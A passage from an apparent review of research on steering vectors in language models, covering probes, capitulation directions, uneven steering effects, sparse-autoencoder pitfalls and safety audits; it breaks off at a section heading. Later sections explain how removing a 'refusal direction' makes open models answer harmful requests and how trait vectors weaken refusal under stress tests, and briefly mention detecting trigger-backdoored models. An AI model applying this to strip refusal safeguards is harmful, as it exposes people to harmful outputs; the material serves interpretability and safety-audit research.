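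One experiment used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". It added a mean-difference vector for green at different tokens and measured the effect on the probability that the model would answer "green". Capacity was highest at the last token, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven tokens earlier. Steering at "green" therefore had an estimated effect 3.2 times as large as steering at the last token.

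The researchers then tested steering on 16,000 excerpts of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so the vector suppressed the concept it was meant to promote. For small enough vectors, these results partly follow from the formula, since a product is small when one factor is small. The useful findings are that the formula still works for vectors of a practical size and that all three factors vary enough in ordinary text to matter.

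Low responsiveness also limits what better vectors can achieve. As long as the steered text remained reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%, so steering mostly shifts probability among continuations that are already plausible. Because random vectors showed the same pattern, the limit probably comes from the context.

### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

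Capacity helps explain the weakness of probes. In the same experiments, mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probes of the same length, and both had more than random directions. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that they could push 1.3–1.5 times as hard along a probe direction for the same side effect. For small vectors, the KL divergence is approximately

½ · strength² · capacity²,

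so a direction with less capacity needs a stronger push to disturb the model equally. But the truthfulness probes still steered much less than the mean difference after this adjustment. Low capacity can't be the whole problem, and poor alignment with the behaviour probably accounts for much of the rest.

Shafran and Geva used their measurements to build what they call causal probes. For each concept, they averaged the sensitivity over many examples and kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity. They then trained an ordinary linear probe, and after each training step they removed any part of its weights outside those directions.

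The restriction improved the median steering score by 17% in Llama 3.1 8B, 23% in Mistral 7B, 57% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 118% in Gemma 2 9B. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So the ordinary probes relied partly on directions that helped predict the concept but had little effect on the output.

However, causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which is much easier to compute. Their advantage is that one direction can both detect and change a concept fairly well. But they use one average set of sensitive directions for each concept, so they can't adapt to contexts where different directions matter.

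### Removing a direction

Another way to test a direction is to remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, in which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions and followed each correct answer with several kinds of objection, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

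For each model, they computed the mean difference between cases where it gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question. They tested each direction's predictions on questions left out of its calculation and required an AUROC of at least 0.70. In three models, they then removed the direction v, a unit vector, from the activations at every layer by replacing h with

h − (v·h)v.

| Model | AUROC | Correct answers abandoned for wrong ones | Change after removal, in percentage points (95% interval) |
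|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions predicted capitulation better than directions computed from shuffled labels. Removing the two weaker predictors had no detectable effect, while removing the strongest reduced capitulation by about 27%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction predicts behaviour, not just its statistical significance, indicates whether it influences behaviour.

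Three models are limited evidence for that conclusion. The interval for the smallest one includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction could have as large an effect as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. Only the Llama result rules out an effect of that size, and Llama got stuck repeating itself in 13% of these conversations, with or without the direction. The researchers also planned to test Qwen2.5 14B, which had an AUROC of 0.720, but postponed the test because of the cost. The cases they compared always involved different kinds of objection, so the directions may partly reflect the user's wording. The study is a useful warning that a direction can carry information about a behaviour without controlling it, but it doesn't establish a threshold above which directions start to affect the behaviour.

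Even a clear null result, like other failed interventions, wouldn't prove that a model ignores the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends using probes to find candidates for causal tests. It also recommends treating successful steering as evidence that a direction influences a behaviour, not as an explanation of how the behaviour works.

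A direction can also be useful for monitoring without controlling a behaviour. The survey describes models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Simple linear probes detected the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99, even though their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

### Larger models and less concrete concepts

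Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The covariance argument applies to models of any size, but how large the gap is depends on how a model's activations vary and which directions its later layers use. Both could change with scale or further training.

Most of the concepts tested are also simple. Sadeghi and Becker could measure sentiment with 16 words, and Shafran and Geva chose concepts that particular tokens express. A word list can't measure deception in the same way, because a lie and an honest answer may use the same words. Truthfulness is closer to deception, but the test only measured which of several prepared answers a model preferred, not whether the model would mislead someone in conversation.

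The side-effect limit has a similar weakness. It applies only to the next token after neutral sentences, so two vectors that look equally harmless by this measure might do very different amounts of damage over a long answer or on a difficult task.

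## Tests of steering vectors: uneven effects and side effects

Most of the steering results above are averages over many inputs. A vector that works well on average can still do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite of the intended effect on others, and it can change more than the intended behaviour. Researchers can predict fairly well which behaviours can be steered reliably in multiple-choice tests, but they are much worse at predicting what a vector will do on a particular input or what side effects it will have.

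### Vectors that backfire

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, as they answered multiple-choice questions about an assistant's attitudes and personality. For some behaviours, the mean-difference vector made the intended answer less likely on almost half of the questions. The researchers called these inputs anti-steerable.

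Some of the variation came from the answer format. The models were easier to steer towards some answer labels than others, such as "Yes" rather than "No", even though the team had balanced the labels in the training data. This bias explained much of the variation for some behaviours, but for others most of it remained unexplained. The same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both models, so how well steering works probably depends more on the behaviour or its questions than on the particular model.

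Braun looked for the cause in the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of 1,000 questions, one set for each behaviour. One question, for example, offers $10 now or $100 after a week. To build a vector for short-sightedness, Braun appended each answer in turn, recorded the activation at the answer's letter, and averaged the differences over 250 questions. On 500 other questions, the effect of the vector was the change in

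m = logit(intended answer) − logit(other answer),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. Adding the vector lowered m on about a third of all questions. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

### Agreement and separation

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a behaviour would steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the differences for individual questions and the steering vector. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector:

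d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋)).

A d′ of 2 means the group averages are two standard deviations apart. Behaviours with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversals, and these rank correlations were all statistically significant.

A steering vector averages the differences between the two answers to each question, and it is shorter than those differences when they point in different directions. Comparing the lengths therefore gives an idea of how much the directions vary. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences all have similar lengths, as they roughly did, their average cosine with the steering vector is one divided by this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than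 0.25 for the least. Even a good steering vector was typically about 60 degrees away from the difference for any one question.

Braun added each vector at its natural length, so shorter vectors changed the model's activations less. This may explain some of the small effects. The reversals are harder to explain this way, because shortening a vector doesn't change its direction.

Braun also measured separation along the directions of trained classifiers. The activations for the least steerable behaviours overlapped along the mean difference but separated completely along the classifiers' directions, although the gap was narrower than for steerable behaviours. Complete separation means little here because the classifiers were trained on 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, where some direction will almost always split that many points perfectly, whatever their labels. A probe's accuracy on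 its own training data therefore doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

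‖v‖² / (total variance₊ + total variance₋),

where v is the mean difference. Unlike d′, it counts the variation in every direction, not just along v. They measured steerability as the average increase in m for each unit of steering strength.

| Predictor | Correlation with steerability in the six models |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 |
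| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Manifold capacity is high if the two groups stay separable after a random projection into very few dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the individual differences fill.

The correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for the dataset, so it mainly reflects differences between layers and models. The ratio may therefore help developers choose a layer as well as a behaviour. However, part of the correlation may come from the length of the mean-difference vector, because a longer vector raises the ratio and also makes each unit of steering strength change the activations more.

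Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations as sums of overlapping features, one of which was the target. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and the target's true direction. It correlated weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33) and not at all with the largest overlap between any two features. In this simulation, a low ratio indicated that the vector was poorly aligned with the target's direction. But every simulated target had a single direction, so the result can't show what a low ratio means for a behaviour without one.

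### A predictor that failed

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing and talking like a pirate to deception and imitating Marie Curie. They found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering quality, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Their measures differ from Braun's in ways that could explain the disagreement. They didn't divide the separation by the spread within each group, so two groups could be far apart by their measure and still overlap. It is also unclear what the separation compares, because one passage in the paper describes a difference between average activations and another describes a difference in how strongly the training examples express the trait. For steering quality, they used GPT-4.1's average score for the trait in the steered text, not the change from unsteered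 text, so a trait that the model already shows without steering would score well.

For these reasons, the result doesn't refute d′ or directional agreement. But Bas and Novak tested free text, which is closer to how people use language models. Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, scored only answers to multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether their predictors work for open-ended writing.

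### Is one straight line too simple?

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Adding the same vector to every activation then can't work well, and reliable control would need a more flexible transformation.

One argument for this view is that better prompts didn't help. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet their average effects were similar, and the vectors from each kind of prompt moved 29–43% of the questions the wrong way. A behaviour that steered badly with one kind of prompt usually steered badly with the others.

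In the same experiment, when the prompts began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, the training differences agreed much more closely in direction, and ten pairs of examples were usually enough for a stable vector. But these vectors steered no better than the rest, probably because every pair contained the same contrast between two instructions, which made the differences similar whether or not they captured the behaviour. Directional agreement can help to compare behaviours when the prompt format stays the same, but choosing the format with the highest agreement won't necessarily give a better vector.

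Low agreement doesn't prove that a behaviour is non-linear either. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) mention in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter version of the study, that the training examples may fail to bring out the behaviour consistently. A dataset could also mix several behaviours under one name, each with its own linear direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai's figures for intrinsic dimension give Braun's view little support. If complicated shapes were the main obstacle, behaviours whose differences fill more dimensions should steer worse. But the overall correlation between intrinsic dimension and steering success was weakly positive in all six models, and it was negative only for the personality datasets. This is weak evidence, though, because intrinsic dimension is a crude measure of shape.

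### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the uneven effects of steering to overlap between concepts, which has different consequences for different inputs. Their explanation still treats every concept as linear.

If an input has activation r, and activation r_c would lead the model to write fluent text expressing the target concept, then the ideal push for that input is r_c − r. This push is the central axis of an imaginary cylinder. It is the sum of contributions from several concepts, because fluent text about a new subject also differs from the original in other ways. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel out because the contributions add up to a vector along the axis.

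In two dimensions, the ideal push might be (3, 0), the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (2, −1) from everything else. A steering vector comes from an average over other inputs, so it will point slightly away from the ideal direction. The vectors (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) are both off by 9.5 degrees, so they have the same cosine with the ideal push. But (3, 0.5) leans towards the target concept and raises its reading by 2.5, while (3, −0.5) leans away and raises it by only 1.8.

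A model's activation space has thousands of directions perpendicular to the axis. The hypothesis simplifies them to a normal plane, which contains the target concept's perpendicular direction and the main perpendicular direction of the other concepts. The plane's sensitive sectors are the directions in which the target concept outweighs the others. A steering vector that tilts into a sensitive sector brings out the concept at low strength, while one that tilts elsewhere may bring it out only at higher strength or suppress it.

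Gao and colleagues argue that researchers can estimate how far a steering vector deviates from the axis, because that depends only on the vector and the axis. Researchers can't tell from these whether the deviation falls in a sensitive sector, because the sector depends on the mixture of concepts. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures can add up to the same difference vector. Average steerability should therefore be measurable, even though the outcome for a single input remains uncertain.

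### Tests on 100 concepts

The team tested these ideas on 100 concepts from AxBench in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. One experiment shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis. The concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. The hypothesis predicts both effects, but shrinking part of the vector also makes the whole vector shorter, which could cause the same effects.

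They also derived a formula for steerability,

‖v_d‖^(m+n) · sinᵐθ · cosⁿθ,

where v_d is the ideal push and θ is its angle to the steering vector. As they varied the sum of the exponents, the formula's correlation with measured steerability rose to a single peak, as predicted. The researchers chose the exponents that fitted best, so this is a fairly easy test to pass.

A third test compared pairs of inputs for each concept. If the ideal push determined the sensitive sector, inputs with similar ideal pushes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The team found no statistically significant correlation (−0.034). This supports the practical claim that outcomes for single inputs are hard to predict, but noisy measurements or some other cause of variation would give the same result.

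Maps of individual inputs are more direct evidence. The researchers optimised several steering vectors of different lengths for one input and used PCA to find an axis and a plane. They then varied the sideways direction and measured how likely the model was to produce a target sentence. Some sideways directions made the sentence more likely and others made it less likely, and these directions stayed roughly the same as the push along the axis grew. The sideways direction therefore seems to matter, but the maps don't establish that overlapping concepts are the reason, because the plane came from optimised vectors rather than from the directions of known concepts.

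Braun's findings and the cylindrical hypothesis are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Braun's measures predict which behaviours steer well on average, while Gao and colleagues try to explain why steering affects individual inputs differently. In Braun's data, the effects of different prompt types agreed well across behaviours but much less across individual questions, where the effects of some pairs of prompt types were negatively correlated.

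Neither study isolates the cause. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that, even for a linear concept, a vector's effect also depends on which next tokens are already likely and how later layers respond in that context. Curved representations, overlapping concepts and differences in context could all contribute, but existing experiments don't show how much each one matters.

### Damage to the rest of the answer

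A vector that produces the intended behaviour may make the answer worse in other ways, so a high score for the trait isn't enough to judge it. As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, most traits became more noticeable up to a point and then faded, while coherence and relevance kept falling. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. The steered averages include very high strengths that a developer would avoid.

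How well steering worked also depended on the behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on expressing the trait, and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of a scientist's life. This is plausible for public figures, where steering did worst throughout. It is less convincing as a general rule, because in another analysis in the same paper, personality traits peaked lower than personas such as pirates.

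### Separate features, mixed effects

Overall quality scores can't show which concepts a steering vector has changed besides its target. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured these side effects using four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The team used an artificial grammar to generate about 383,000 labelled sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." They could adjust how often two concepts occurred together, for example by making most sentences about science positive.

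They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The SAE features contained nearly all the information about the four concepts, and most features tracked only one concept, so by these measures the SAEs had disentangled the concepts well. But each concept was spread over many features, and probes needed at least ten of them to perform best. When the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5, most methods, including supervised probes, became worse at identifying them.

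The researchers then steered each concept with the feature that seemed to have the largest effect on it, and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in all the concepts. They defined selectivity as

|change in the intended concept| / Σ|changes in the other concepts|,

where each change is in the logarithm of a probability. A selectivity of 1 means that the intended concept changed as much as all the others put together. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.62, and most were close to 0.3. At 0.3, the total change in the other concepts was more than three times the intended change, although no single one of them need have changed more than the intended concept.

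Correlations in the SAE's training data don't seem to be the main reason for the low selectivity, which was about the same with a correlation of 0.1 as with 0.9 in most cases. Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1. Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that the features act on separate subspaces, even though each one changes several concepts. Measuring each feature's side effects separately could therefore be enough to predict what a combination will do, at least in this setting.

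The experiment may exaggerate the side effects. The researchers set each feature to five times its highest natural value, far outside the range on which they had checked their probes. A probe's reading could change on such unusual activations even if the model's text didn't. They also steered one feature at a time, although each concept needed about ten features. The two models were small and the sentences simple, so we can't use the figures to judge how selective steering is in general. The more general finding is that a feature can look specific when researchers read it and still have broad effects when they change it.

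### Overlap between unrelated features

Interference is one likely source of these broad effects. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interference between features with unrelated meanings affects the model's output.

They used SAEs with 32,768 entries for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Each entry had a short description written by a language model. They used text embeddings of these descriptions to group entries with similar meanings, then paired each target entry with others from outside its group. They sorted the pairs by the cosine between the two entries' directions in the activation space of Pythia or GPT-2. This separates similarity in meaning, as judged from the descriptions, from overlap between directions in the model.

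The team steered along one member of a pair and measured whether the next-token probabilities moved towards the other. If T is the set of tokens that most strongly activate the target entry, the measure is

Σₜ p(t) · max_{s∈T} cos(eₜ, eₛ),

where p(t) is the probability of token t and eₜ is its embedding. The score rises if the model gives more probability to tokens that resemble the target's tokens.

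Steering with an unrelated entry moved the output towards the target, and the effect was larger for pairs with more overlap. This held when the researchers used a much stricter criterion for "unrelated" and controlled for the remaining similarity between the descriptions. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. GPT-2 Small's extra layers might dampen a change made halfway through, but depth can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 2B is deeper still and showed a larger effect than GPT-2 Small. Part of the difference seems to depend on how the researchers measured the effect.

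Some overlaps may be useful to the model, as with the related words in Prieto and colleagues' small networks. Gong and colleagues looked for indirect relationships between the paired entries but found one in only a minority of cases. The other pairs might overlap by accident because space is limited, or they might be related in ways that the short descriptions missed.

Pairs that occurred in both small models also predicted shifts in larger ones, including Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that different models share some overlaps. But this evidence is less direct than the evidence from the small models, because the steering tests on larger models used another kind of vector instead of SAE directions. In the small models, the size of that vector's effect hardly depended on the overlap, so something else may have caused the shifts in the larger models.

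A developer who uses a steering vector can change behavior that the vector's name and training examples don't suggest. This might include refusal, which matters for safety audits.

### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

Running a steering vector through an SAE and listing the active entries can give a badly wrong list of the vector's hidden effects. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, using a corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B.

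An SAE's encoder usually adds a constant to each entry, so it computes something like ReLU(Eh + b). If the input is zero, the output is ReLU(b), which contains no information about any text. The team compared this output with the SAE's reading of the steering vector. Four of the five strongest entries were the same, with similar strengths:

| SAE entry | Steering vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
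| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The list therefore mostly described the SAE itself. Ordinary activations contain a large component that is nearly the same for every text, and the SAE's constants cancel it. For entry 4888, the constant is about 86, because activations normally have a strongly negative value along that direction. Taking a mean difference subtracts one group's average from the other's, which removes the shared component and leaves the constants with nothing to cancel. Making the steering vector as long as an ordinary activation doesn't restore that component, so the SAE's reading of the vector remains misleading.

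SAEs also can't represent a steering vector's reduction of a feature, because they never give a feature a negative strength. Of the features active on the training prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative examples than on the positive ones. The steering vector should reduce these features, but the SAE gives them a strength of zero.

A reduction in one entry can look like an increase in another. Entry 14004 was strongly active only on the negative examples, and its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with the direction of entry 3517. Moving one unit away from 14004 therefore raises the reading along 3517 by 0.82. The SAE's decomposition of the steering vector included 3517, although that entry was rarely active on either the positive or the negative examples.

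Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the original activations and then subtracting the results. If a feature has a strength of 2 on the positive example and 7 on the negative one, the difference is −5, which correctly shows a reduction. This keeps the SAE's inputs within their normal range, but it combines the errors from two SAE runs, and they left testing it to later work.

Even an accurate list would describe only what the vector adds at one layer, not how later layers respond. Mueller and colleagues tested several SAE designs, including one that learns from contrasts between activations and so suits steering vectors better. It identified the known concepts better than the other SAEs, but its features steered Gemma 2 2B no more selectively than theirs.

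### Predicting side effects in advance

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict side effects from simple statistics of each SAE feature. The study covered 300 features in each of four models. It measured two kinds of problem by steering each feature on a variety of texts:

- Stability is the average size of the cosine between the change in the next-token scores on one text and the average change over all texts. It is 1 if steering always moves the scores along the same line.
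- Collateral spread is the number of SAE features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05. For the final comparison, Duan divided this number by the size of the change in the next-token scores, so that weak interventions didn't look clean just because they did little.

The predictors included how closely a feature's direction overlaps with its nearest neighbours, which other features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction would affect the next-token scores if it went straight to the output. A regression on these statistics predicted the number of later features affected, with a rank correlation of 0.56 in GPT-2 Small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. Duan's predictions from how often or how strongly a feature was active were less accurate.

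Duan then ranked features that the regression hadn't seen, chose 25 to 32 from each end, and steered them on new texts. Each cell gives the result for the features predicted to be clean, then for those predicted to be messy.

| Model | Stability (higher is better) | Collateral spread per unit of effect (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.486 and 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707, not significant |
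| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214, not significant | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212, not significant | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The ranking reduced collateral spread by about a quarter in Llama and improved both measures in GPT-2, but the benefit in Gemma was tiny. The low stability in the two larger models is more striking than the differences between the groups. The average cosine was about 0.2, so even the supposedly clean features changed next-token scores very differently from one text to another. Tan and colleagues found the same unevenness, though they used mean-difference vectors instead of SAE features and measured two answers instead of all tokens.

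The best predictor of collateral spread varied by model. It was overlap with neighbouring features in GPT-2, which fits the results on interference, and the direct effect on the output in Llama and Pythia. When Duan replaced Llama's SAE with one that had four times as many entries, the regression still beat the simpler baselines, but choosing features that it predicted would steer cleanly worked less consistently. A developer would therefore have to steer a few hundred features and fit a new regression for each model and SAE before predicting collateral spread for the rest.

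The count of affected features also combines intended changes with unwanted ones. Steering a feature for dogs should affect later features for pets and barking, so a good vector could have a high collateral spread. To distinguish the two kinds of change, researchers need to decide beforehand which behaviours should stay the same and test those directly.

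## Safety audits of steered models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A steering vector for an apparently unrelated trait can weaken refusal, which is a safety problem even if the vector also has its intended effect. AI companies also steer models during safety tests, to find out whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. In both cases, the results depend on what the vector changes besides its intended target.

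### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference between each model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at each token that the chat format adds after the user's request. For each model, they kept the difference vector that best controlled refusal on separate requests while changing little else.

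Removing this direction from the activations at every layer and token made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

These experiments show that the direction strongly affects refusal, but not that it is the only factor. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in one benchmark when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt.

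The name "refusal direction" is also ambiguous. The vector is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it could represent the harm in the request as well as the decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety in several languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful when its refusal is suppressed.

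### Several directions for one behaviour

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent, instead of averaging activations, to search for refusal directions. They looked for a direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. Removing it also had to leave the model's answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

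The trained directions had fewer side effects than the mean difference. Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Removing the mean difference lowered its score to 52.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7.

They then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, in the form of a cone:

r = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero.

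The vectors bᵢ are perpendicular. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. It excludes the rest of the plane because moving along −b₁ would weaken refusal. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly, especially in the smaller models.

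Later layers could convert all the directions in a five-dimensional cone into the same signal, so the cone may not reflect five separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found evidence of such links when removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

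Several directions passed this test in each model. Each new direction tended to affect refusal less than the one before, but still far more than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together affected refusal more than removing the mean difference.

This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. It is less clear how many of these directions the model normally uses, since gradient descent can find directions that change the output through unusual mechanisms. The researchers found input text that lowered the activation along one independent direction, so at least that one responds to text and not only to edited activations. They trained all the directions towards the same target responses, so a wider set of targets might reveal other directions.

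*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Their directions differed, and similar kinds had more similar directions. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis with SAEs suggested that this is because the kinds share a core of features, while the features specific to each kind mainly affect the style of the refusal.

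### Trait vectors that change refusal

A steering vector that overlaps with the refusal direction shifts the activation's projection onto it, as it would for any other direction. If the vector has length 10 and a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction, each unit of steering strength lowers that projection by 2, whatever trait the vector is supposed to represent.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using nine mean-difference vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and a preference for short-term rewards, none of which was explicitly about refusal. They gave the models 100 harmful requests, first unchanged and then in two standard stress tests designed to weaken refusal. A language model judged whether each response was unsafe.

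On the plain requests, steering usually changed the rate of harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. Under the stress tests, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the vector and the model. A developer who tested a steered model only on plain harmful requests could therefore miss most of the increase in harmful compliance.

Some effects match the traits' names, but others don't. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models comply more, as one might expect of a model that tries harder to please. But a vector for being aware of oneself as a text model raised harmful compliance, while vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Someone choosing a vector by its name might expect the one for opposing LGBTQ rights to make a model less safe in every respect.

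A steering vector's name describes only the contrast that researchers had in mind, but a mean difference also picks up other things. The vector's effect on refusal depends on how everything it contains, taken together, lines up with the refusal direction. The vectors that raised compliance mostly pointed against the refusal direction, and those that lowered it mostly pointed along it. Subtracting the vectors roughly reversed their effects, as expected from their dot products with the refusal direction. For the LGBTQ rights vector, hostile statements may resemble the harmful requests used to compute the refusal direction, so adding the vector would make any request look more like one to refuse. This is a guess, but it would explain why an offensive trait can make a model more cautious.

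### How well overlap predicts the effect

For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast harmful compliance changed with steering strength:

slope = (compliance at +1.5 − compliance at −1.5) / 3.

They then fitted a straight line to predict this slope from the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The table gives the share of the variance in the slopes that the cosine explained.

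| Model | Plain requests | First stress test | Second stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

In the first stress test, which gave the main result, overlap explained at least 85% of the variance in five models and almost none in the smallest. Steering changed the smallest model's compliance by only 1.4 points on average in that test, compared with 20.6 points in Qwen2.5 14B, so there was hardly any variation to explain. Overlap predicted the smallest model's behaviour well in the second stress test, though.

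Each of these fits uses only nine vectors, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the relationship appears in 17 of the 18 cases. This makes the cosine a useful warning sign, and it takes almost no compute.

Li and colleagues also report that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. In the first stress test, a 0.1 decrease in cosine was associated with about 19 more points of harmful compliance per unit of steering strength in Qwen2.5 32B, but only about 4 in Llama 2 7B. This trend is less certain because it nearly disappears on plain requests and the cosine ignores the length of the vector. If steering vectors are longer in the larger models, one unit of strength changes their activations more.

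The same overlap affected harmless requests. In the Qwen models, adding the self-awareness vector reduced false refusals, while adding the vector against LGBTQ rights increased them sharply. So a vector that seems to improve safety may only make the model refuse more requests of all kinds. Ordinary capability tests wouldn't reveal either problem. Accuracy on two knowledge benchmarks mostly changed by less than five points, and the largest change, 12.3 points in Qwen2.5 7B, was an improvement.

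### Removing the known refusal direction

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, removing that overlap from the steering vector should help. The researchers subtracted the part of each steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. They did not remove the direction from the model's activations, so the model could still use it normally.

The average change in harmful compliance shrank modestly in every model, by an average of 15–25% in the five larger models and 11% in the smallest. In Qwen2.5 14B under the first stress test, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

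Overlap with the known refusal direction predicts the effect well, but it may cause only part of it. A vector that points against this direction may also point against other refusal directions that researchers haven't measured, so the known overlap would still be a good indicator of the total damage. This explanation fits the results of Wollschläger and colleagues. Later layers might also convert what remains of the vector after the removal back into a change along the refusal direction, as happened with some of the perpendicular directions in their experiments. The removal test shows that the known direction contributes to the effect, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

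### Learning which part to remove

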